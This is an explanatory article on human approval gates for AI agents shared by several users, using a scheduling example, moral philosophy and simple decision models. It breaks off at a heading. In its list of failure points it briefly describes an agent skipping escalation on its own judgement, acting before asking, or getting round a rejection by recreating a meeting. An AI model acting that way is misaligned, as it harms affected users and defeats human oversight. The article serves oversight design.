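# Human approval before an AI agent acts against one user's interests for the benefit of others

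## What an approval gate for conflicts between users is

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent's action waits until a human with the right authority approves or rejects it. Organisations that run agents mostly think of these gates as protection against dangerous actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises them to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A gate can also protect one user of an agent from the others. An agent that works for several people will sometimes find an action that helps most of them but goes against the interests of one, and the organisation that runs it may require human approval before the agent takes that action.

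An agent here means an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines rather than only answering questions. Most current agents consist of a large language model and the software around it, which engineers call a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that the harness runs, in which the model receives a view of the current state, chooses an action, executes it through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. A scheduling agent, for example, reads calendars, picks a slot, writes to the calendars and checks that the invitations went out. An approval gate sits in this loop after the agent chooses an action and before it executes it.

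### Agents built for one user

Designers of AI agents have usually assumed that an agent serves one user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an agent that plans and executes actions "on behalf of a user", although it also argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of assuming a single user to the way developers train the models. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages with fixed roles: system instructions, user and assistant. When three people write to the same model, the software typically puts all their messages in the single user role, with names attached. Developers then train the model on human preferences, usually reduced to a single reward number, which can't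 show that an answer pleased one person and hurt another.

According to *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a new coordination protocol, the two protocols the field is growing around also assume a single principal, meaning one person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. One of them (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and the other (A2A) lets an agent hand subtasks to other agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, find the same assumption in benchmarks and training recipes. Their own work adds a third party, someone the agent deals with for its principal, such as the buyer when the agent is selling a used car. That agent has a clear duty to stay loyal to the seller, but loyalty can't settle a conflict when both people are principals.

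For a long time, assuming that an agent has only one user was a reasonable simplification. If one person owns the calendar and lives with the consequences, that person can weigh an action's harms against its benefits and approve it.

### One agent, several people

Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, reported in August that most work with coding agents still ran between one person and one agent, out of everyone else's sight. The news was that Slack, the workplace messaging service, had begun to put such agents into channels where a whole team can steer them. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) calls agents that work with many people at once "multiplayer agents". The research has followed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that began with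 one user and came to involve more people, and 53 of the 58 date from 2025 or 2026. They drew 118 separate risks from these studies, of which 31 arose in companies and other organisations, 7 in health and care settings and 6 in households. (Those counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and are no guide to how often things go wrong.)

A personal assistant can borrow its user's access rights. For an agent in a shared channel, Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* raises the question "whose permissions apply?" In its own product, Anthropic gives the agent its own accounts and lets an administrator decide, channel by channel, what it can reach. This is a sensible way to control access, but it leaves open whether the agent may use that access against one member of the channel. An agent that can write to everyone's calendar, for example, can disrupt one person's schedule without any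 further permission.

People may also see less of what their colleagues are doing than they would without the agent. In SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), a product from the company behind the Grok models, a team shares one bot while each person's conversations with it stay private. This privacy is welcome, but it means that one person can ask the bot for something at a colleague's expense, and the colleague may not find out until it has happened.

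Most importantly, the agent's action can now benefit one person and disadvantage another. A clinic's booking agent could push back one patient's appointment to fit in three others. A household's agent could set the heating to suit the majority. A delivery platform's agent could reroute a courier so that five customers get their food sooner, but a sixth customer's food arrives cold.

### Ana's meeting

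A team of five shares a scheduling assistant. One of them, Ben, asks it to find a better time for the weekly meeting. It finds a slot that would give Ben and three colleagues 3 points of convenience each but take 5 from Ana, because she would lose the hour when she collects her son from school. The team's total would rise by 4 × 3 − 5 = 7 points, but Ana would be worse off, and all the gains would go to the others.

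The points are only an illustration, and real systems rarely have such numbers. A calendar, for example, holds free and busy blocks and perhaps a note, but nobody has measured how much a missed school run matters compared with a colleague's longer lunch.

Yang and colleagues write the general problem as choosing the action *a* that maximizes Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), where *U*ᵢ is how well the action serves user *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight someone has assigned to that user in advance. With equal weights and the points above, the assistant moves the meeting. The general formula also includes two hard rules, which exclude an action however high its sum. One protects the precedence of people with more authority, and the other protects the confidentiality of private information. For their meeting-scheduling test, Yang and colleagues add a rule that the slot must fit the stated availability of every required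 attendee. This would help Ana only if she is a required attendee and has told the assistant about the school run.

Another rule of this kind would be an individual-level constraint, which limits how much the agent may harm any one user, whatever the total benefit to others. Suppose the operator, the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets its rules, decides that no change may leave any one user more than 2 points worse off. Moving the meeting crosses that limit, and would still cross it if forty colleagues gained 3 points each and the sum were +115. An override is an action that crosses the limit for the sake of other people. Ben, whose request would lead to the override, is the requesting user, and Ana, who would be worse off, is the affected user.

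An approval gate keeps the limit but lets the agent cross it, only after a human has said yes. This is a compromise between two other policies. If the operator forbade overrides altogether, the meeting would stay where it is, even in a week when the others face a deadline and Ana's mother could easily fetch the boy. If the operator dropped the limit and had the agent go by the total benefit, Ana would lose whenever enough people stood to gain. The human who decides is called the approver, handing over the decision is called escalation, and the condition that sends an action to the gate is called the trigger.

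The triggers in common use would probably not apply in Ana's case. Zhou and colleagues list the typical risk signals as sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence on the agent's part. Moving a meeting exposes no sensitive data, anyone can move it back before it starts, and the assistant may be confident that it has found the best slot. A gate for conflicts between users therefore needs a trigger based on how an action affects each person. The operator can write this trigger as a rule in advance, such as "any move into an hour that someone has marked as private", or leave the agent to raise the matter when something looks wrong. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, provides for both kinds of review. A written rule does not depend on the model's judgement, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw.

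### Before, during and after the action

"A human in the loop" is too broad a term to be useful for Ana's gate, though many people would call it that. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the term blends ideas from aviation, where the human prevents harm, from autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and from machine learning, where the human supplies training data. People use it for approval before an action, monitoring during it and review afterwards. The difference matters to Ana because, if the human does nothing, an agent that needs approval won't act against her, but one that is only monitored or reviewed will.

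When approval is required beforehand, an agent cannot act against one user's interests for the benefit of others until a human approves. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define this arrangement by its causal structure: the process cannot produce its output without the human's contribution. They call the human's action a gate. For example, if an agent needs approval to move a user's meeting and the approver is on holiday, the meeting is not moved.

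With monitoring, by contrast, the system goes ahead by default and the human can stop it, which makes the human a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. Ana's team lead might watch a feed of calendar changes, or have ten minutes to veto each one, and if the lead doesn't respond, the meeting moves. Baum and Laux draw the line between two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one step the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. The screens for the two steps could look almost identical, but only on the second does the computer act without a response.

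Review after the assistant has acted comes too late to change that decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Their feedback can improve later answers, but the student has already read the earlier one. Someone who reads the assistant's log on Friday can likewise change the rule for next month, but Ana has already missed the school gate. A Friday review is an approval gate if the assistant holds its proposed changes all week and releases them only after a human signs off. However long the delay, the human still decides before anything takes effect.

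Some reviewers look only at overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as oversight "over the loop" and warns that it "sees individual harm late". When users' interests conflict, this kind of oversight can miss the harm altogether. The overall figure for Ana's team is +7, so a reviewer who reads only the total will record a success.

Prior approval is still not the right choice for every action. The same work rates it as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and notes that reviewers start to rubber-stamp requests when there are many of them. It considers prior approval impossible for every step of an agent's long task. It recommends a mixture of controls, with prior approval for actions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. Overrides could plausibly be added to that list, provided they are rare enough for someone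 to read each request.

### From the conflict to the decision

Six things have to go right between the assistant finding the new slot and Ana's calendar changing or staying as it was. If each had an independent 90% chance of going right (an invented figure), all six would go right only about 53% of the time. Because these probabilities multiply, a well-designed approval screen is not enough by itself.

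1. The agent notices the conflict. It has to connect the school run with Ana and count its loss as a cost to her. This fails if the assistant looks only at the total, or if it attaches one person's history to another, as Chen and colleagues report of shared assistants in households, care settings and vehicles.

2. The agent decides to ask. Ana's loss of 5 exceeds the limit of 2, so the trigger sends the move to the gate. This fails if the assistant sees the loss perfectly well and concludes on its own that four people's convenience outweighs it.

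3. The agent, or a rule that the operator has set, chooses the approver. Ben stands to gain, Ana stands to lose, and the team lead may have authority over the meeting without knowing about the school run. Because developers commonly design agents to ask their own user for approval, this fails if the question goes to Ben, who can then approve a cost that he will not bear.

4. The software holds the action. The meeting must stay in place on all five calendars, and no invitation may go out while the question is open. This fails if the assistant acts first and asks second, which, where the step is irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes as "notification rather than control".

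5. The approver decides. Suppose it is the team lead, who needs to see who gains, who loses and what, and whether another slot would do. This fails if the lead has had thirty such requests since breakfast and clicks "approve" without reading, since frequent requests and time pressure can both degrade review, as *Agent-Native Applications* notes.

6. The agent carries the action out or drops it. A yes covers this meeting and this slot. After a no, the assistant leaves the calendar alone and tells Ben. If no answer comes, the meeting stays too, because otherwise the gate has turned into a veto window. This fails if the assistant treats one yes as permission for every later week, or gets round a no by cancelling the meeting and creating a new one at the forbidden hour.

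Some of these failures are harder to find than others. A careless approval appears in the approval log under the approver's name, but the log has no entry when the assistant never notices Ana's loss, or notices it and does not ask for approval. An operator who studies only the log will conclude that the gate is working.

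## Defining the protected interest and the trigger

Before an operator can require human approval for moving Ana's meeting, it has to decide what kind of loss to one user should stop the agent, and how large that loss must be. It also needs a reason to have a limit at all, since moving the meeting would leave the team 7 points better off and the operator could let the agent do it without asking.

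### Why the total may not be enough

Much of the case for a limit goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote in 1971 that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Challenging Utilitarian Justice*, 2023). Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. A person can sensibly put up with a dull week for a good holiday, because the same person gets both. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason the same way about a whole society, where one person may get the dull week and another the holiday.

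Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, describes a family that could move to the city so that a disabled child can have a treatment, although the child would lose friends and the countryside. The parents may move if the child's gains outweigh the child's losses. Steuwer finds the case harder if the losses fall on a second, able-bodied child, but thinks the parents may plausibly move even if that child loses somewhat more than the first one gains. Adding up gains and losses can therefore forbid helping someone who is badly off, as well as permit imposing too much on one person.

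In 1974, Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion from the same complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, rather than as goals to promote. The difference matters when one violation would prevent several others. A may not kill B, for example, even if that is the only way to stop W from murdering three people. People can waive these rights, however, as a boxer does by agreeing to a match. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define constraints more generally, as moral restrictions that may require someone not to maximize the good and that don't come from special relationships.

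These philosophers were writing about killing, torture and theft, and nobody has a natural right to a weekly meeting at ten. A weaker claim still applies to Ana. Ben's gain does not make up for her loss merely because it is larger, so she is entitled to some further reason. Even this claim needs a limit. Steuwer discusses critics who object that, if nobody may ever impose a loss on one person for the benefit of others, morality could never require even a small sacrifice. A shared calendar could hardly work under that rule, which is a good reason to let the agent impose small losses without asking.

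Defenders of adding up harms and benefits across people can reply that this doesn't require imagining society as one big person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Nozick, a utilitarian can say that it is rational to reduce burdens whoever bears them, and that a person planning a holiday is just the special case in which one person bears them all. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, adds that enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough slightly lesser injuries are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross defends this seemingly absurd conclusion by pointing out that it is sometimes right to raise a speed limit, which trades a few lives for many people's convenience.

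Derek Parfit's version, quoted in the blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), matters more to anyone who runs an agent, because agents make the same kind of decision repeatedly. In his example, a rule for just over a million people always gives one person an extra year of life rather than giving everyone else an extra minute. If the rule is applied once for each person, everyone gains a year but forgoes a million minutes, or about two years.

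The same thing can happen in Ana's team. Suppose there are five proposals, each of which would take 5 points from a different member and give the other four 3 each. If the operator forbids them all, each member avoids one loss of 5 but forgoes 4 × 3 = 12, so everyone, including Ana, ends up 7 points worse off. This result depends on a different member losing each time. If the school run makes Ana the loser every time and all five proposals are allowed, she loses 25 points and each of her colleagues gains 15.

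Many people who accept constraints let them yield when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls this view threshold deontology. On this view, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but might be permitted to do so to save a thousand. The threshold can be fixed, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. Either way it is hard to say why it should lie at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred. It also invites manipulation, since someone who is one life short could pull another person into danger in order to reach it. (Ben could do much the same by inviting more colleagues who like the new slot.)

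With an approval gate, the operator does not have to fix this threshold in advance. The operator still has to decide how large a loss sends an action to a human, but the approver decides case by case how large a benefit would justify that loss. This judgment is still difficult, and two approvers may well draw the line in different places. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones that good consequences can override. In those terms, the limit is hard for the agent and soft for the approver. The paper also gives a reason for keeping a judge of some sort, which is that strict rules sometimes produce unacceptable results and sometimes fail to cover unforeseen cases. Aristotle's remedy for both problems was a judge who could correct or supplement the law.

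### One user or every user

Parfit's argument looks strong only when one considers all the meetings the assistant will ever move, not just this week's. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma shows that considering decisions together rather than one at a time can change what an agent ought to do. An agent that cannot bear moral responsibility stands in for some human, but it is often unclear which one, a difficulty Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for an individual, such as its user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a designer or regulator, who settles at once how thousands of copies will behave.

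In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which averages 1.5 people saved. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in this. Now suppose a designer must fix the same choice for a hundred independent cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the riskier one saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, so the cautious policy looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

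If agents copy the caution of individuals, the results across all cases will almost certainly be worse. If agents follow the designer's view, a company or a government takes control of choices that individuals used to make differently from one another, and users have to live with decisions they would not have made. Thoma does not think splitting the responsibility avoids this dilemma, because somebody must first decide whether the problem is one case or a hundred.

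A shared assistant makes the individual answer even harder, because it cannot stand in for "the user" when Ben wants the move and Ana does not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk with an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. The five team members may have five different attitudes, so their assistant has to be closer to a tool, and somebody other than Ana or Ben will have to choose the limit.

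The designer's view seems to favour going by the total in cases like Ana's only if the losses are spread across the members. Thoma deliberately sets aside who bears a risk, and notes that the standard theory of rational choice ignores it. The theory can't distinguish between harming one of two people for certain and tossing a fair coin between them, although the coin seems fairer. Suppose the assistant makes a hundred moves, each taking 5 points from one randomly chosen member and giving the others 3 each. Each member can expect to gain 100 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5) = 140 points, and the chance that a given member ends up behind is below one in ten thousand. If Ana always bears the loss, the team's total is the same, but she ends up 500 points down. A designer who looks at all the cases together therefore has good grounds to go by the total when the losses are spread out, but when they always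 fall on Ana, the large number of cases makes the total more predictable without offsetting her losses.

### The floor and the trigger

The weighted sum from the previous section, with the set *F* of permitted actions written in, is:

maximize Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), for *a* in *F*

Yang and colleagues build fixed weights and benefits into their tests and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. They use a fixed ranking of users by authority only for their benchmark and do not recommend it, warning that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. An operator who adopts the formula must therefore still decide how much each user counts.

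The individual-level constraint adds a floor for each user. Let *b* be the baseline, for now the situation if the agent does nothing, and let δ be the loss that the operator is willing to let the agent impose without asking. An action respects the floors if, for every user *i*,

*U*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*b*) − δ

The agent holds an action for approval when two conditions are met:

1. For at least one user, *U*ᵢ(*a*) < *U*ᵢ(*b*) − δ.
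2. The weighted total rises: Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*) > Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*b*).

Suppose everyone on the team starts at 10 points and δ is 2, so each person's floor is 8. Moving the meeting would put Ana at 5 and the other four at 13. Ana would fall below her floor and the total would rise from 50 to 57, so the assistant asks for approval before moving the meeting.

If an action breaks a floor without raising the total, the agent drops it. This spares the approver some pointless requests, but it relies on the agent's estimate of everyone's benefit. As Steuwer's family example suggests, it can also mean that a human never reviews an action that helps a badly-off colleague but harms someone else slightly more. An operator who worries about either problem can give the badly-off colleague more weight, or remove the second condition and require approval for every action that breaks a floor.

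The table compares this trigger with four other rules. The Pareto rule allows a change only if someone gains and nobody loses. In the next column, Ana is the worst-off member of the team, and her points count three times.

| Proposed move | Total alone | Pareto rule | Ana counts three times | Absolute limit, δ = 2 | Limit with a gate, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana −5, four others +3 each | Move | Stay | Stay | Stay | Ask |
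| Ana −1, four others +3 each | Move | Stay | Move | Move | Move |
| Ana −5, forty others +3 each | Move | Stay | Move | Stay | Ask |
| Ana −5, four others +1 each | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The Pareto rule would block nearly every change in a busy team, because someone usually prefers the old time. Setting δ to zero and keeping the approval gate is less strict, but it would send every small objection to the approver.

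Giving Ana's loss more weight protects her only when few people benefit. With a weight of three, her loss counts as 15, which outweighs the benefit to four colleagues but not to six. Extra weight for the worst-off also depends on how well someone is doing overall, whereas the floor depends only on how much they lose. If Ana were the best-off member of the team, she would get no extra weight, however much she lost from the move.

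An absolute limit uses the same floor as the gate, but below it the limit blocks the action instead of asking a human to approve it. It suits losses that no benefit to colleagues could justify. For other losses, Parfit's argument shows a drawback, because the limit blocks a change even when the same people would gain from it over a year.

A requirement for human approval can turn back into a weight in a calculation without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology reports that a threshold which rises with the wrong may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism with weights. Likewise, an approver who says yes whenever the benefits are at least three times the loss is applying a formula that the agent could apply faster. A human approver is useful for considering what the points leave out, such as whether Ana's mother can pick up the boy that day.

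### What the floor protects

A floor on points protects Ana's overall position, so the agent can avoid triggering the approval requirement by giving her something in return. It could move the meeting and also write a tedious report for her, which is worth 4 points to her. Her net loss would be 1 point, and no one would ask for her approval.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar ambiguity in Nozick's account of rights using the legal distinction between liability rules and property rules. A liability rule lets others take what is yours without your consent if they compensate you fully, while a property rule requires your consent regardless of compensation. A liability rule seems adequate for the time of Ana's lunch. It is much less attractive for the hour in which she collects her son, because the agent can't know what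 would make up for losing that hour and may be wrong to think the report does.

An operator can therefore set different limits for different interests. For ordinary convenience, it can set δ at 2 and count what the user gets in return. For health, pay or an hour that someone has marked as private, it can hold any adverse change for approval, however small and whatever the compensation. Listing these interests also removes some of the false precision, since the agent can see that an hour is marked private without assigning points.

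### Ten small moves

A limit on each action does not stop small losses from adding up to a large one. Suppose that over a quarter the assistant makes ten changes to the calendar, each of which takes 1 point from Ana and gives her four colleagues 3 each. She never loses more than 2 points in a single change, so none reaches the gate. By the end she has lost 10 points, twice what she would have lost in the move that the gate was meant to stop, and the team's total has risen by 110. The baseline for each change is the calendar as the last change left it, so Ana's floor drops by a point every time.

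This can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant that picks the best slot each week will keep inconveniencing the same person if hers are the only hours the others don't want. It could also happen on purpose, if Ben learns that five small requests get through when one large one does not.

A cumulative budget closes most of the gap. The software keeps a running loss *L*ᵢ for each user, which starts at zero and changes with every action:

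new *L*ᵢ = max(0, old *L*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ(*b*) − *U*ᵢ(*a*))

A cumulative limit holds any action that would take someone's running loss above a budget *B*. With *B* = 4, Ana's first four small moves go through, and the fifth, which would take her loss to 5, goes to the approver. She can lose 4 points through small moves before a human reviews one, instead of 10. The limit on single actions stays in place, so a single loss of 5 still triggers the gate at once.

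Benefits reduce the running loss, so the budget can distinguish members taking turns to lose from the same member always losing. If the five members take turns to lose 1 point and gain 3 whenever someone else loses, nobody's running loss rises above 1, and the approver receives no requests. The formula never lets *L*ᵢ fall below zero, because otherwise the agent could use old favours to Ana to offset heavy losses in a single month. The approver has to see the running loss as well as the latest change, since a loss of 1 point looks trivial by itself.

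The budget adds up separate losses, which can understate the harm when they interact. A commenter on *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* gives the example of painkillers, where one dose may be fine but fifty in fifty minutes are not. If the after-school club gives away Ana's son's place after the tenth late pick-up, the tenth small move harms her far more than the first.

Losses can also be too small for the software to register. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man wired to a device with 1,001 settings, who receives 10,000 dollars each time he turns it up by one. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, but at the top he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Norcross doubts that the steps make no difference, and considers the suggestion that the man could detect a difference by comparing each setting with zero instead of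 with its neighbour. The same check works for Ana's losses. If the assistant rounds each loss of 0.4 to zero, twenty such losses never enter the budget, but comparing her current week with her week at the start of the quarter would show a loss of 8.

### Has, expects or is entitled to

So far the baseline has been what each person would have if the agent did nothing. This version is the easiest to build because the software can read the current calendar. But it protects whatever people already have, including what they got by asking first. Suppose Ben took the best slots in January and the assistant now proposes to share them out. Ben would fall below his baseline, while the baseline would do nothing to help the colleagues who have put up with the bad slots since January.

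The operator could measure losses from what each person is entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontology describes similar reasoning in medical ethics. Some philosophers treat switching off a life-support machine differently from killing if the doctors who connected the patient are only returning the patient to a "morally appropriate baseline". For a calendar, that baseline might be the working hours in Ana's contract. If her current arrangement is worth 10 points, her contract guarantees 6 and the new slot leaves her with 5, she loses 5 points measured from her current arrangement and 1 measured from her contract. With δ at 2, only the first loss triggers the gate. Measuring from entitlements is fairer to Ben's colleagues, but it protects people with detailed contracts better than people with informal understandings, and software often can't find out what someone is entitled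 to.

A third baseline is what the person reasonably expects. Ana may have no right to leave at three, but she may have enrolled her son in a school across town because she has left at that time for two years. This baseline accounts for this kind of reliance, which the other two miss, but it is the hardest to verify.

The current situation is probably the best baseline for the trigger. Some cases in which the person had no good claim, such as Ben's, will then need approval, but the approver can consider entitlements and expectations and say yes. If the agent measured from entitlements alone, an informal arrangement like Ana's could disappear without anyone having considered it.

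### Uncertain effects

The assistant will rarely know how much a move would harm Ana. Suppose the new slot leaves a 20% chance that she is late for her son, which would be a loss of 8 points, and otherwise does her no harm. Her expected loss is 1.6, which is under the limit. But options with the same expected value can carry very different risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, and hardly anyone would think them equally attractive.

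One remedy is a chance constraint, which Greene and colleagues propose to cap the risk that an agent breaks an ethical rule. The agent would hold the action if Ana had, say, a 5% or greater chance of losing more than δ. This catches the 20% risk of a late pick-up but misses a 1% chance of losing 100 points, so the operator needs a much lower cap for losses that grave.

A cap on each person's risk can still allow a large total harm when many people are exposed. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts from the principle that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The second option would kill five people on average, but a limit on individual risk could allow it because no single person's risk is large. An agent with millions of users therefore needs a check on the expected number of serious losses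 as well as on each user's risk.

### Losses that do not compare

The total assumes that a point for Ana is worth the same as a point for Ben. It may not be, and if users report their own points, Ana has a reason to exaggerate hers. There may also be no correct way to compare the two. Norcross calls two outcomes incomparable if neither is better and they are not even roughly equal. He shows that a rule for choosing between such outcomes gives no useful guidance, because it forbids both if an action must be at least as good as every alternative, and allows both if it is enough that no alternative is better.

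This problem affects the floor less than the total. The first condition of the trigger compares Ana's situation before and after the move, without comparing her to Ben. Only the second condition adds up different people's points. Where such sums mean little, the operator can replace that condition with a weaker one, such as requiring that the requesting user still wants the action after learning that it would leave a colleague worse off. Using the same δ for everyone still involves some comparison between users, because it assumes that 2 points mean roughly the same to each of them. The human approver has no better scale than the agent, but can at least ask Ana how much she minds.

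### People who are not users

Ana's son, who would be standing at the school gate, is not a user of the assistant. The formula adds up benefits to users only, so his loss counts only as far as Ana feels it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe alignment as a matter between an AI system, its users, its developers and society at large. An operator who sets floors has to decide how much of society to include.

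The approval trigger could set a minimum level of protection for anyone whom an action foreseeably affects, but the agent would often have to guess at the interests of people whose accounts, calendars or stated preferences it doesn't have. It is more workable for the operator to name the groups that its agent regularly affects, such as children and patients' carers in a clinic or couriers on a delivery platform, and to hold for approval any action that would cause someone in those groups a serious loss. This trigger does not protect people outside the named groups.

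### When doing nothing also harms someone

Suppose a colleague, Carla, starts medical treatment that clashes with the current meeting time. She would lose 6 points if the meeting stays at that time, and Ana would lose 5 if it moves. If the baseline is what happens when the agent does nothing, Carla is already at her baseline, so software that follows the rule will record moving the meeting as a loss to Ana and a gain to Carla. It will never flag the decision to keep the current time.

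Some moral theories support this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts holding a baby's head under water with failing to lift a baby out of a puddle, and explains that, on one common view, only the first is absolutely prohibited. But even someone who accepts this distinction would want an onlooker to help the baby, and the team lead would presumably want to know about Carla.

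The operator can fix part of this by applying the floors to inaction too, with a baseline that doesn't depend on what the agent does, such as Carla's position before the treatment began. Both options then break a floor, so the agent has no permitted action and should present both to the approver instead of asking for a yes or no to the move. The philosopher Thomas Nagel considered a test that fits this case. As Steuwer describes it, the test is to choose the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. The largest single loss is 6 if the meeting stays and 5 if it moves, so the test favours moving it, whatever the other three prefer. Nagel doubted that the test was a complete answer, and a one-point difference between two guesses is a weak basis for any decision.

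Waiting for approval still benefits Ana, because the meeting isn't moved until someone answers. If the treatment is on Thursday and the approver reads the request on Friday, Carla has been harmed without anyone having decided that she should be. The request therefore needs to include the time at which the delay will start to harm her.

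## When asking a human is worth its cost

Even if the answer comes in time for Carla, the approver has to stop other work to read each request for approval, and the team can't plan its week until the answer arrives. Asking is worthwhile only if it prevents enough bad overrides to make up for the interruption and delay.

### Act, ask or leave it alone

An agent that has found a possible override can carry it out, ask a human first, or drop it. Let *p* be the chance that the override is wrong, meaning that a well-informed approver would reject it, and let *q* be the chance that the actual approver then stops it. Let *L* be the loss if a wrong override goes ahead, and *c* the cost of asking. (*L* is a single loss here, unlike the running loss *L*ᵢ in the cumulative budget.)

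If the agent acts, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it pays *c* for certain, and a wrong override still gets through with probability *p*(1 − *q*). Asking is cheaper than acting when

*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pqL* > *c*.

Suppose moving Ana's meeting has a 10% chance of leaving nobody to collect her son, which would lose 50 points, and asking a human first always loses 2 points. An approver who catches every such mistake saves 0.1 × 1 × 50 = 5 points on average, so asking is worthwhile. If the approver catches only 30% of them, the saving falls to 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points lost by asking. The break-even catch rate is 40%.

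The rule compares asking with acting but leaves out doing nothing, so it doesn't settle whether the agent should go ahead without asking. Let *G* be the team's net gain if the move is right. Acting is then worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and leaving the meeting alone is worth zero. The table compares the options when all four of Ana's colleagues benefit (*G* = 4 × 3 − 5 = 7) and when one of them is on holiday (*G* = 3 × 3 − 5 = 4).

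| Option | *G* = 7 | *G* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Ask an approver who catches every mistake | +4.3 | +1.6 |
| Ask an approver who catches 30% | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Leave the meeting alone | 0 | 0 |

When *G* is 4 and the approver is unreliable, the best choice is to leave the meeting alone. When *G* is 7, acting without asking scores higher, but only by setting Ana's possible loss against her colleagues' gains, which is the kind of reasoning the individual-level constraint is meant to restrict. An unreliable approver doesn't justify dropping that constraint, so the operator's choice is between asking and leaving the meeting where it is, and asking scores only 0.8 points higher. An approver who stops 30% of the wrong moves and none of the good ones approves 97% of all requests, and about 7% of the approved moves are still wrong, compared with 10% without review.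 With a child's pick-up at stake, the operator may reasonably prefer to leave the meeting alone until it has found a better approver.

Approvers also reject good overrides. If they do so with probability *r*, asking beats acting only when

*pqL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*rG*.

With *G* = 7 and an approver who catches every mistake, asking is still worthwhile if the approver wrongly rejects 20% of the good moves, because the expected harm prevented (5) is greater than the burden of asking (2) plus the expected benefit lost to wrong rejections (1.26). At 50%, the lost benefit rises to 3.15 and asking is no longer worthwhile. An approver who rejects everything would catch every mistake but be useless, because no good move would go ahead.

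Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a similar threshold for a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The stronger model gives its own answer, so it can fail at a task that the small model would have got right. Leaving aside the cost of the remaining computation, the small model should hand over when its chance of success is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is now the stronger model's chance of being right. With *q* = 0.9 and the same costs as before, the threshold is 86%, so a small model that succeeds 90% of the time should keep the task. The simpler rule doesn't count right answers replaced by wrong ones, so it would favour asking a helper who catches 90% of mistakes, since 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5 is more than 2.

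Whether to ask therefore depends on how good both the agent's and the human's judgment is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a robot that has to choose a repair after a failure. The human it can ask is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected costs are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. This case is simpler than Ana and Ben's because the robot and its human want the same outcome, while Ana and Ben don't.

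### Who estimates the chance of a mistake

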